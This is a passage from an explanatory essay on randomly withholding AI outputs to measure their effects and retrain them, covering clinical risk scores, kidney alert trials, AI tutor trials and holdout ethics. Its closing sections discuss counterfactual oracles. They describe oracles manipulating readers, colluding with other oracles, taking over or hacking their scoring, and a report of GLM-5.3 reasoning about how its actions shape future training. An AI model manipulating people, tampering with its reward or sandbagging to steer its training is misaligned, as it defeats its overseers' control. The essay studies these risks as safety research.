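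However, the model may have seen the outcomes during training, since the papers came out in 2007. If free access raised a paper's citations and the model remembered them, adjusting for its predictions could remove part of the effect. Lowe and colleagues found that the ten qualities helped more than the direct question about citations, and that the model never suggested *Science* when they asked where to submit the *Science* papers. These findings suggest that the model wasn't relying on memory, but the evidence is indirect, because a paper's fame could also influence how the model judges its writing. An operator can avoid the problem by using a model whose training ended before the draw and giving it no records written after the draw.

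Predictions should only supplement real outcomes. In a survey experiment about organ donation, Arbour and colleagues used a language model to predict how each person would have answered under the other condition. The estimated effect using these predictions was −0.28, while the estimate from the real answers was +0.04. Subtracting the predictions without scaling them by θ avoided the bias but increased the variance by 36%.

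### Measuring an effect and retraining a model

Estimating an average risk usually takes fewer withheld cases than estimating a separate risk for each type of patient. The 41,000 patients in the 5% holdout would have about 820 events, which is enough to estimate an average risk of 2% to within about 0.14 percentage points. If the hospital divides them into 50 types with 820 patients each, a type with the same 2% risk would have about 16 events, and the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Estimating each type's risk as precisely as the average would take 50 times as many withheld cases, or about two million.

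A model can be fitted with fewer cases if it assumes that risk factors combine in a simple way, because every patient then helps to estimate the risk of the others. About 12,000 pregnancies could therefore be enough to refit the ASPRE score, which is fewer than the hospital needs to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. So retraining does not always need more data than measuring an effect. But a flexible model that reads scans or doctors' notes makes fewer assumptions and may need far more data. Lowe and colleagues note that randomised trials are often too small to fit a predictive model to text or other complex data.

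One compromise is to train a large model on the plentiful live records and use the withheld cases only to correct its predictions. The correction might have just two parameters, one for raising or lowering all the predictions and one for stretching or compressing the differences between them. This would work if contamination had left patients in roughly the right order of risk. It would fail in the pre-eclampsia example, where aspirin lowered the recorded risk of the women in most danger below that of many others. The hospital would then have to relearn the order from withheld cases.

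### Outcomes that take a long time

A hospital that scores women's risk of pre-eclampsia early in pregnancy may wait months to learn who develops it, and a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. This delay adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. If the bank judges three-year loans by whether borrowers repay in full, its newest complete data come from loans it made three years ago.

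The operator can use an early proxy, such as a missed payment in the first six months. Such proxies are often also more common than the final outcome, which makes effects easier to detect. At Penda, independent doctors rated the records of a random sample of visits. Diagnostic errors were 5.5 percentage points less frequent in the AI group, and detecting a difference that large takes only about 1,200 visits per group if the visits are independent. Detecting the difference in how patients felt would have taken about 26,000 answers per group.

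But a proxy can improve when the final outcome doesn't. The doctors at Penda judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Conversely, if aspirin prevented pre-eclampsia without changing blood pressure in mid-pregnancy, a hospital that used blood pressure as its proxy would wrongly conclude that the score had no effect.

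A proxy gives the right answer if the AI affects the final outcome only through the proxy, and if the proxy and the outcome are related in the same way with and without the AI. Past records can't establish this for a new AI, so the operator still has to collect final outcomes for both withheld and shown cases and check whether the proxy predicted them equally well in each.

Arbour and colleagues suggest using AI predictions as early proxies, but only as an idea for future research. Such a proxy could bring the contamination back if the model that produced it had learned from live records. Training the model on the final outcomes of earlier withheld cases would avoid this, but those cases take just as long to collect.

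## Whether it is right to withhold a useful output

A permanent holdout keeps withholding the AI's output from some patients, whereas a clinical trial ends once it has answered its question, and everyone can then have the better treatment. Ansari and colleagues say that such a holdout amounts to a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, which is harder to defend as doctors build the tool into their work and it becomes standard care. A patient without the tool's output may then be at risk, or may unfairly get less of the staff's attention.

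A stronger form of the objection is that the hospital already has a score it trusts and withholds it from a pregnant woman at random, even though calculating it would cost almost nothing and her doctor would want to see it. The record of her pregnancy will improve the next version of the score, but too late to help her, so she takes a risk for the benefit of strangers.

The risk to each woman may be small. On the published ASPRE figures, about one held-out woman in 310 develops pre-eclampsia because she has no score. Only 3% of women are held out, so before the draw each woman's added risk is about one in 10,000. She also benefits from a score that is up to date only because earlier women went without theirs. The arrangement looks fair before the draw, but afterwards some 12,000 women are worse off than everyone else, and none of them agreed to it. Much of the disagreement is about whether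 to judge the arrangement before or after the draw.

### The errors that fall on everyone else

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that a holdout "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that it is often unethical not to use one. A holdout limits the harm from missing or poor predictions mostly to the people in it, whereas the alternatives make the score inaccurate for the whole population.

They accept that this argument has limits. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, the cost k₁ in their equations is infinite, and the hospital must settle for a score well short of the best. A holdout is easier to accept when the outcome is not life-threatening and doctors usually detect it anyway. Their examples are tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections.

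The argument depends on having no good alternative, and Ansari and colleagues dispute this for hospitals that keep good treatment records. Showing that a holdout leads to fewer cases overall also doesn't show that it is fair to the women it harms.

### Who should go without

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues examine that question using four standard principles of medical ethics. They agree with Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues that holdouts are generally necessary for updating scores; the two papers share two authors, Aslett and Liley. They compare three ways to choose the holdout: drawing individual patients at random, drawing whole hospitals or areas at random, and asking for volunteers.

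**Beneficence**, the duty to do good, gives reasons both to use an accurate score and to withhold it from some patients. A doctor should use it for the patient in front of her, but if every doctor does so, later versions of the score get worse for everybody. A regulator responsible for all patients should therefore prefer a random holdout. Volunteers for a holdout would give up the score knowingly, but they are unlikely to be typical, and a score fitted to them would serve other patients badly.

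**Non-maleficence**, the duty not to do harm, limits what consent can justify. If withholding a risk score could seriously harm patients, it may be wrong to do so even if they volunteer. But a score that underestimates the danger to high-risk patients also does harm.

**Autonomy** is the patient's right to decide. When a score is withheld, she and her doctor can still choose any treatment they could have chosen with it, but she loses information that might have changed her mind. She also has no say in whether the doctor uses the model.

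**Justice** is a reason to draw individual patients, because a lottery doesn't single out any group. Drawing whole areas gives neighbours the same care but makes care depend on where people live. With volunteers, doctors might pressure patients who find it hard to refuse, and members of an under-represented group might feel obliged to take part so that the score works for people like them.

Chislett and colleagues also raise a concern about honesty, because a patient who doesn't know she is in the holdout would reasonably expect her doctor to use a score if one were available.

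Chislett and colleagues apply these principles to two real models. SPARRA, a Scottish score, predicts a patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. A holdout could be acceptable for SPARRA because the outcome is not imminent, the score is a small part of what a family doctor considers, and going without it would probably do little harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction every 15 minutes for patients who are already in hospital, and the treatment it prompts can save lives. These patients are in no condition to give proper consent. Chislett and colleagues say that a holdout could be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", with or without consent.

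They conclude that a hospital can make a case for withholding scores without consent if the outcome poses no immediate serious danger and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. Selecting whole clusters may add some protection, provided the clusters are representative. They also want patients and clinicians involved in the decision, because withholding scores secretly could damage trust in the health system.

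They acknowledge that this advice makes holdouts easiest to justify where holdouts are least needed, because the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous an inaccurate one generally is. The sepsis example assumes that the model still works. If it has become inaccurate, hiding its alerts might not harm patients, but a hospital that never hides them will struggle to discover this.

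### Whether equipoise can survive after launch

Doctors usually justify randomised trials by appealing to *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty among experts about which arm of the trial is better. If nobody knows whether a new drug is better than the old one, then as far as anyone can tell, a patient loses nothing by being assigned one of them at random.

Chislett and colleagues argue that this justification doesn't work for a score already in use. They think equipoise could exist only until the score is shown to be effective, and that there is no reason to use a score that is no better than ordinary care. They see a holdout as a way to maintain good care rather than to gain knowledge, so they think it needs a different justification.

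A third possibility is that a hospital has used a tool for years without anyone establishing whether it works. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a good example. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it. Many American health systems and the UK's National Health Service introduced automatic alerts before there was good evidence that they helped patients. The alerts apply a simple rule to a blood test result rather than using a learned model, and they report an injury that has already begun, so they are only a rough guide to what a predictive AI would do.

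*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For a random half of the patients, an alert popped up when a doctor or other prescriber opened the record. For the rest, the system logged an alert that nobody treating the patient saw. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, received dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

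At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the group without alerts. The alert group had 59 deaths, about 27 more than it would have had at the other group's rate. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson writes that his team checked that they hadn't accidentally swapped the two groups, looked for harmful treatments such as excess fluids, and reviewed every death at these hospitals, but found no explanation.

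The difference may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to analyse each hospital, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without them, though not significantly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that alerts kill patients, but much better evidence that a hospital shouldn't assume an alert helps merely because it gives doctors true and relevant information.

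Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, got a similar result at a hospital in Nanjing. They analysed 2,208 patients, and the alerts included advice on treatment. Doctors gave intravenous fluids to 82.6% of patients in the alert group and 61.8% of the others, and the alerts roughly halved the use of a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. But kidney function was no better in the alert group, and 35.6% of that group died within 28 days, compared with 34.0% of the others (a difference that could easily be chance).

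Li and colleagues count ten studies without randomisation, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. A hospital that relied on the weaker, non-randomised studies would have thought it wrong to withhold alerts.

The largest summary is a meta-analysis by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which covers 41,837 patients in 13 studies, only six of them randomised. The death rate was 15.7% with alerts and 16.7% without, a difference that was not significant, and the data make a 10% reduction in the risk of death unlikely. Kidney injuries were 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, but the results differed between randomised and non-randomised studies. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to have dialysis, though Chen and colleagues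 rate the evidence for this as very uncertain. The increase could mean that the alerts did harm or that doctors treated serious cases more readily.

So equipoise about these alerts lasted long after many hospitals had launched them, and it may have to be resolved again for each new version. In *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, Zoler reports on a later trial with more than 5,000 patients, which limited the alerts to people taking drugs that could worsen the injury. More of these drugs were stopped, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. A predictive model changes more often than an alert like this, since every update is a new version, and the patients and treatments around it change too.

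Equipoise justifies a holdout only while it is unclear whether the score helps patients. If the holdout shows that patients do worse without the score, the hospital must either stop withholding it or rely on the argument that later patients need an accurate score.

### AI tutors that helped and harmed

Three trials published in 2026 suggest that educators were also right to be uncertain about AI tutors. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, June 2026) announced the results of a Google DeepMind trial with 1,763 students at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions, in about half of their mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group, which the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, describes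 as significant. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

A trial at the University of Maryland, published in October, found the opposite. The provost asked for the study before making an AI assistant available to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). A randomly chosen half of 30 instructors added the assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Across all 2,379 students the drop was 0.29, but the evidence for it was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

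Students with the tutor also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tutor replaced some of the activities through which students learn, although these figures can't prove it.

A third trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved learning but did not change engagement or satisfaction. The three trials don't contradict each other, because the tools, the students and the teachers' roles were all different. But they make it hard to predict whether a student who goes without a particular tutor is missing out, since the students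 without one at Maryland were better off.

All three trials tested access to a tool, and none withheld a system already in general use. The control students did not lose a tutor they had come to depend on, and the universities and schools were not collecting outcomes to retrain it. These trials therefore support testing an AI before everyone has it, but they help much less in deciding whether it is right to take one away from students who rely on it.

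### Why people object to experiments

Some opposition to withholding may come from a dislike of experiments in general. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this dislike, with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Each participant read about one of three plans, which were to print safety instructions on the doctors' badges, to put the instructions on posters, or to assign patients at random to one method or the other and see which worked better. People were generally content with using either method for everyone, but rated the experiment as less appropriate.

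Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019) that this pattern could arise even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose one person rates badges 5 and posters 3, and another rates badges 3 and posters 5. Each method gets an average of 4. If both people judge the experiment by the method they like less, it gets an average of 3. In general,

E[min(A, B)] ≤ min(E[A], E[B]),

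where A and B are a person's ratings of the two methods.

To settle this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people each rate both methods and the experiment. People often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both methods (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*), so the paradox can't explain all of the aversion.

This aversion is a poor reason to reject a test of an unproven AI, because giving the AI to everyone is also an experiment, but one without a control group. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar point about universities, where instructors are trying out AI in their own ways and it is hard to draw general lessons from the results. But Meyer and colleagues studied choices between two acceptable policies. When a hospital has good evidence that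 a score prevents illness, someone who objects to withholding it is reasonably objecting to the worse policy rather than to the experiment itself.

### Consent and the law

The hospitals in the kidney trials didn't ask patients for consent. Wilson lists three main conditions his team had to meet for an ethics board to waive consent. The study must not infringe patients' rights or welfare, it must be impractical to do with consent, and it must involve no more than minimal risk. The second condition was easy to meet, since the researchers couldn't reasonably tell a patient about her kidney injury and then ask her not to mention it to her doctor. They had thought an alert containing only information was bound to be minimal risk, but after the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals they were no longer sure.

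For a holdout, the board would have to consider the risk of *not* seeing the output. That risk is harder to call minimal when there is better evidence that the output helps, so a waiver is easiest to get when the output may not help.

American rules on federally funded research contain conditions much like Wilson's, and since 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed similar waivers in minimal-risk studies of medical products. But the federal rules define research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a hospital that withholds scores only to refit its own model could call this quality improvement and might avoid ethics review altogether. Chislett and colleagues' argument that a holdout is not mainly a research tool could have the same effect, though they clearly want more scrutiny. Wilson describes how a hospital can introduce an alert with no real oversight,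 yet may be unable to get permission to study it.

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a rule that specifically requires or forbids random withholding as part of monitoring an AI after launch. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn after launch, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and random withholding is one way to do this. In the United States, the FDA can approve a plan for future updates to a medical AI in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new approval for each one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned in 2023 that letting makers update models without fresh approval could allow contamination to go unnoticed. A maker could presumably include random withholding in its plan, but would still have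 to comply with the rules on research and patient care.

In the United Kingdom, a hospital doesn't always need consent to fit a model to patients' records or to use a score in their care. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may be different, because it is not done for the patient's benefit. But they say that asking each patient for consent would probably bias the sample and might be impractical.

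As a compromise, the hospital could tell all patients that it withholds some scores at random, and let anyone opt out before the draw. Those who opted out would always get their scores. If a share q of patients opt out, and their average risk is higher than the others' by d, the holdout underestimates the population's average risk by qd. With d = 2 percentage points, the error is 0.1 points if 5% opt out and 0.8 points if 40% do. In the second case, the hospital would also learn that many of its patients object.

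### When to stop

An outside board examined the Yale trial's results halfway through. The guidelines were to stop early if the P value was 0.001 or less for benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm, so it took less evidence to stop for harm. But the board looked at all the hospitals together, and the two non-teaching hospitals joined only after this analysis, so it could not have detected the deaths there. *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results* describes a later study with a separate safety analysis for non-teaching hospitals, after which an outside board would decide whether to continue.

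A trial can stop when the benefit is clear, but a permanent holdout needs different rules, because a hospital that uses one for retraining already expects patients to do better with the score. The hospital could set a limit in advance on how much worse held-out patients may do, such as two additional cases per 1,000, and stop or shrink the holdout if the difference exceeds that limit. If patients do better without the score, the hospital should switch the score off for everyone.

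Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If the score has no effect and a hospital tests 20 separate batches of patients at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one test will be significant is 64%. With a threshold of 0.005, it is about 10%. But with a stricter threshold, the hospital takes longer to detect real harm, and with a small holdout it may need years to detect a difference in rare outcomes. Reviewing individual deaths can help, although at Yale it revealed no pattern.

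### Designs that lower the cost

Withholding a score does the least harm when the patient's risk is close to the treatment threshold. Suppose aspirin prevents 60% of cases of pre-eclampsia, and the side effects of treating 100 women are as bad as three cases. The net benefit of treating a woman with risk r is 0.6r − 0.03 cases, which is zero at a risk of 5%. If a hidden score means that a woman with a 6% risk goes untreated, the expected loss is 0.006 cases. For a woman with a 20% risk, it is 0.09 cases, or 15 times as much. Equipoise is also most plausible near the threshold, where doctors could reasonably disagree about treatment.

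Withholding only scores near the 5% threshold would show whether the threshold is in the right place. The hospital could not refit the whole score this way, because it would learn nothing new about the women at highest risk, whose recorded outcomes aspirin changes the most. It could instead withhold 10% of scores near the threshold and 1% of the highest ones, then give those cases weights of 10 and 100. This protects most high-risk women but makes the estimates for them less precise. It also relies on the current score to identify them, so the protection fails if that score has become badly wrong.

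Instead of withholding an output entirely, a hospital can hide it for a set time and then show it. This works well for getting a doctor's independent opinion. A radiologist could record her own reading of a scan before seeing the AI's, which would take her a few minutes and deprive the patient of nothing. Delay works less well for measuring outcomes, because only what happens during the delay is free of the AI's influence. An hour is too short to learn anything about pre-eclampsia, which may take months to develop, and in sepsis even an hour's delay could be dangerous.

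A hospital could also let a worried doctor reveal a hidden score. This makes the holdout safer, but doctors will tend to reveal the scores of patients in more danger. Dropping these patients from the data would make the score too low, and keeping them would bring back some of the AI's influence.

**Phased introduction.** If a hospital system can't launch an AI everywhere at once, it can decide by lottery which hospitals get it first. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, all sites start without the AI and switch to it one after another in random order. No site loses anything it already had, and by the end every site has the AI.

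*For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Nguyen and Menon, 2021) describes a stepped-wedge trial at five hospitals in the United Kingdom, covering 10,017 kidney alerts that came with a checklist of care. Patients had shorter stays, but deaths within 30 days did not change. An earlier study of the same checklist at one hospital, the Royal Derby, had found fewer deaths. Its more insistent alert might explain the difference, but it was also not randomised. In a large American health system, the death rate among patients with kidney injury fell from 10.2% before alerts were launched to 9.4% afterwards, but other improvements in care over that time could have caused the fall. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers can compare sites with and without alerts in the same month.

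However, the comparison ends when the last site switches, and after that no outcomes are free of the AI's influence. The hospitals could also phase in each later version, but the sites still waiting would be using the previous version, which would influence their patients' outcomes.

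## Whether the design could work for powerful advisers

A hospital or a payment company can record the outcomes of thousands of similar cases, but a powerful adviser would get questions about almost anything, and the most important ones might never have been asked before. The counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody read, was designed for such an adviser. Its best answer is the outcome that would occur if nobody read the answer, provided that it can't tamper with the scoring and that its answers depend only on the reward in the current episode. Even if both conditions hold, the design has practical problems.

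### Questions that come only once

If a government asks an oracle whether a ceasefire will hold, and the erasure rate is 1%, ministers will almost certainly read the answer and the oracle will get no score. If the answer is erased, the oracle gets a single score, but ministers never see its answer. Either way, the government never collects a sample of comparable ceasefires.

A defender of the design can reply that the incentive doesn't require a sample. The oracle answers before the draw, so even a question that nobody will repeat has a 1% chance of being scored, and the most accurate answer has the highest expected score. This is a good reply for an oracle that chooses answers by their expected score. It is weaker for a model that has only picked up habits from past feedback, because those habits come from other kinds of question. If an operator gets a million questions a year and 100 of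 them are about wars or epidemics, it can expect to score one of the 100. The model can tell when a question is about a war, so the habits it learned on other questions may not carry over.

Michaël Trazzi worries that a counterfactual oracle could be dangerous before it has learned much. It rarely gets feedback, so it may try answers almost at random, and people read nearly all of them. One could happen to persuade them to release it, though this seems very unlikely because random text is hardly ever persuasive. Trazzi's more practical concern is that Armstrong and O'Rorke give the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer, which could confuse a learning algorithm. If the score is the negative squared error, for example, zero is also the reward for a perfect answer. The operator can avoid both problems by training the oracle on historical data first and skipping the update after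 any answer that people read.

### Outcomes that take years to measure

The scoring system also needs a result it can check automatically. A share price in three months is easy to check, but there is no number for whether a new constitution is fair. The effect of a climate policy on temperatures in 2060 cannot be measured until then. A company that replaces its model every six months could not use the results of a model's two-year forecasts to train that model, though it could use them to train a successor.

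Long delays also create a security problem, which Wei Dai calls reward takeover. Suppose the oracle predicts that a hostile government will control the scoring computer in five years. That government could give high scores to erased answers that would have helped it if people had read them. The oracle can't predict which answers will be erased, so it would give the answer that helps the government every time, and people would read it in 99% of episodes. Shorter episodes reduce this risk because they leave less time for a takeover.

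The oracle could be scored quickly if it were asked to predict a judgement instead of an event. For example, it could predict what a panel of experts would conclude about the climate policy after studying it for a month. In erased episodes, the panel would study the policy without seeing the prediction. But the oracle would be rewarded for repeating the panel's mistakes, which is a serious limitation if people want its advice because it knows more than the experts.

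### The cost of hiding good advice

The better the advice, the more people lose each time it is hidden, but the formula for the best holdout size suggests that the total loss grows more slowly than the value of the advice. If people lose V in value for each hidden answer, the best number to hide is proportional to 1/√V, so the total loss is proportional to √V. When advice becomes four times as valuable, the operator should hide half as many answers, and the total loss only doubles.

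That calculation assumes that every answer is worth about the same. But one answer about an epidemic could be worth more than a million answers about share prices, so an operator would be tempted to exempt it from erasure. The oracle would then earn the same reward whatever it answered, and would have no incentive to be accurate. The exemption would also remove the protection where a manipulative answer could do the most damage. A one in 100,000 chance of erasure would preserve the incentive in theory, but it would provide almost no data for learning how to answer such questions.

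### Answers about a world in which nobody read them

A finance minister asks an oracle what inflation will be next year. If she gets no answer, she will postpone her budget. The oracle's best answer is therefore the inflation rate after a postponed budget, though she wants to know what will happen if she goes ahead. Heitzig's objection about the startup founder was similar, but here the missing answer itself changes what people do. As people come to rely on advisers, an erasure will disrupt their decisions more, and the oracle will be predicting the results of that disruption.

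The minister can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what to do after an erasure, such as keeping last year's budget. The answer then describes the result of a known default, which is useful for comparison. She could also ask for a separate forecast for each possible budget and choose the budget by lottery after an erasure. In either case, she has to be willing to follow the plan if an erasure happens.

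She might also ask again the next morning. She would probably read the second answer, so the oracle would have influenced the outcome by the time the system scored the first. The operator could have the oracle assume that all its later answers will go unread too. But with an erasure rate of 1%, ten erasures in a row happen once in 10²⁰ attempts, so no real episode would ever test the oracle's predictions about that situation.

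Imagined situations can also lead a model to predict text written by a hostile AI, a danger Hubinger and colleagues discuss in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They consider how to get useful work from a powerful model that only makes predictions, by choosing what it assumes about the world. Someone might ask it to predict a plan for making AI safe, assuming that such a plan succeeds, but the most likely author of the predicted text may be a hostile AI. They warn that getting more from the model means assuming something less likely, which increases this risk.

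Bayes' rule shows why. Say the model gives a 0.1% chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Researchers have a 0.1% chance of making a certain breakthrough this year without one, and a 50% chance if one exists and is secretly writing their papers. Given that the breakthrough happens, the chance that a superintelligence exists is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 33%.

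Asking for the breakthrough raised the chance from one in 1,000 to one in three. Hubinger and colleagues still think assuming a good outcome can work much better than hoping for one, if the model puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists well below 50%.

A single erasure doesn't have this problem. The draw is independent of everything else in the world, so learning that an answer was erased doesn't make a hostile AI any more likely. But ten erasures in a row are far more likely to result from tampering than from chance, so an oracle that assumed ten erasures might predict a world in which someone had tampered with the draw.

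### Several advisers at once

The guarantee for the counterfactual oracle also depends on people having no other oracle to read. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation, one company's profit is 6 if nobody publishes a prediction and 4.2 + 0.6o if an oracle publishes the prediction o. A single counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6.

Now suppose there are two oracles, each with its own 1% draw, and investors react in the same way whether they see one prediction or two identical ones. When the first oracle's answer is erased, investors still see the second oracle's answer 99% of the time. If both oracles learn from their own erased episodes, their answers settle where

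o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives o ≈ 10.4. The self-fulfilling prediction is 10.5, so a second oracle has removed nearly all the benefit of erasure. Neither oracle has manipulated anyone or broken a rule. Each has accurately learned what happens when people can't read its own answer but can read its rival's.

Asking a second oracle only after the first one's answer has been erased causes a milder version of this problem. The second oracle is scored only if its own answer is erased too. In that case nobody has read any prediction, so it learns to answer 6. But when the first oracle's answer is erased, investors now usually read the second oracle's 6, which raises the profit to 7.8, so the first oracle learns to answer about 7.8. With a third oracle, the first oracle's answer would be about 8.9, and each further oracle would bring it closer to 10.5.

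The remedy is to use a single random number for each question to decide whether to hide all the oracles' answers or none of them. Nobody then reads any prediction in an erased episode, and both oracles learn to answer 6. The number must stay unpredictable until all the oracles have answered, and a public source of random numbers could provide it.

Getting rival companies to follow such a scheme would be hard. They would need to agree on which questions count as the same, since answers to "What will this company earn?" and "Should I buy its shares?" can move the same price. It would be simpler to draw by company and date and hide every answer about that company. But an adviser that kept answering while its rivals were silent would attract their customers. If it published 10.5 and investors reacted fully, the other advisers would learn to predict 10.5 from episodes that were supposed to be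 free of AI influence. People can also run freely available models on their own computers, which a shared draw could not cover. The scheme therefore seems realistic within one company or government agency, but not for a whole market.

Separate draws might also let oracles help each other. An oracle gains nothing from a manipulative message that people read, because its own episode has ended. But the message could persuade people to give other oracles high scores, and an oracle might send it expecting the others to reason the same way and do the same for it. The oracle would have to treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, which is an unusual way to reason. A shared draw would prevent this, because people would never read one oracle's message in an episode where another was being scored.

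### Setting predictors against each other

Competition between advisers can also be a remedy, and it doesn't require hiding any answers. Theorists have usually assumed that a forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers what to do when forecasts do affect outcomes because they determine which action someone takes.

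In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a company chooses between a project with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. A single adviser is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen project's actual outcome. If the adviser is honest, the company picks the better project, and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the company picks the other one, and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the worse project's result is easier to predict. According to the paper, this preference for predictable outcomes could be very dangerous in a powerful AI, since a dead person is more predictable than a living one.

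With two advisers, the company can give each one its own score minus the other's. It also judges each project by the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose the second adviser is honest. If the first claims that the better project has a 20% chance, the company still picks that project, and the first adviser's expected score is −0.22. If the first claims that the worse project has a 90% chance, the company picks it, but the first adviser's expected score is −1.19. An adviser gains no advantage by steering the company towards a more predictable project, because that makes prediction easier for both advisers.

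The paper proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no adviser could do better by changing only its own), the company chooses the best action and receives a truthful report about it. This is an advantage over lotteries, which sometimes require people to take a bad action. In experiments in a toy environment, training with these scores also removed manipulative behaviour that the models had already learned.

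The proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. They also don't rule out collusion by advisers with goals beyond their scores. Two copies of the same model that told the same lie would each score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could score higher by telling the truth while the other lied, but copies that reason identically might not do so.

Competition also serves a different purpose from erasure. It works when forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action, because a forecast for each action then accounts for all of their influence. When the forecast itself changes what people do, competition doesn't recover the outcome that would have occurred without it. If two rival predictors forecast the company's profit and investors react to the average, both predicting 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8. Either could then beat the other by predicting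 a little more, so they would settle only at 10.5.

### What the adviser has learned to aim for

Even with a single oracle and a perfect draw, training may not produce a system that aims only for accuracy in the current episode. Wei Dai lists this among the problems the design leaves unsolved, calling it *inner alignment*, which means making sure a model acquires the goal its training rewards. Another problem on the list is unsafe approximation, where an oracle that can't predict a human expert exactly might instead predict a human-like agent with different values and give advice that reflects them.

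Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that the scoring is secure. In a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, he points out that the score comes from a physical computer in the same world as the oracle. Making that computer very hard to hack is much like trying to keep a dangerous AI in a box, and the operator would still be running a system that looks for ways to cause harm.

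Dai replied that a computer that only stores an answer and measures its distance from an independently produced label must be far safer than a system that rewards answers for their effects. Others argued that ordinary training wouldn't push a model towards hacking the computer. In response, Dai stated the worry more precisely. One model might try to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label, while another tried to reduce the number the computer reports. They would behave identically until hacking became possible, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. Even the first model might try to change the label to match its answer. Dai concluded that the ideal model would act as if it had no influence on the label even when it did, and called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

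The same discussion considered whether an oracle might care about later episodes. One commenter imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model completely after each failure and leaves it alone after each success. The models that survived longest would be those that arranged to succeed in future episodes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead adjusts the model to reduce its error in the current episode, so it should weaken any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for an easier question later. Another commenter thought models might care about later episodes anyway, because a goal with no time limit may be simpler to learn than one that stops at an artificial boundary.

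Companies could also reintroduce the problem by accident. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition and selection between models among the ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without being directly trained to. For example, a company that trained only on erased answers but kept whichever version did best with the public would be selecting for influence over readers.

Current models can already reason beyond a single episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports an example. GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered how its actions might change future models through training, although the researchers hadn't tried to elicit this and the tasks didn't mention training. In some cases, it reasoned that a bad action taken now could be reinforced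 and become more likely later.

GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of attempts to work out what would earn reward during training. So the finding doesn't show that the model had a harmful long-term goal, but it makes it harder to assume that an adviser will ignore everything after the current episode. An adviser with a harmful long-term goal might give a less accurate answer to control how training changed it, and erasure does nothing to discourage this.

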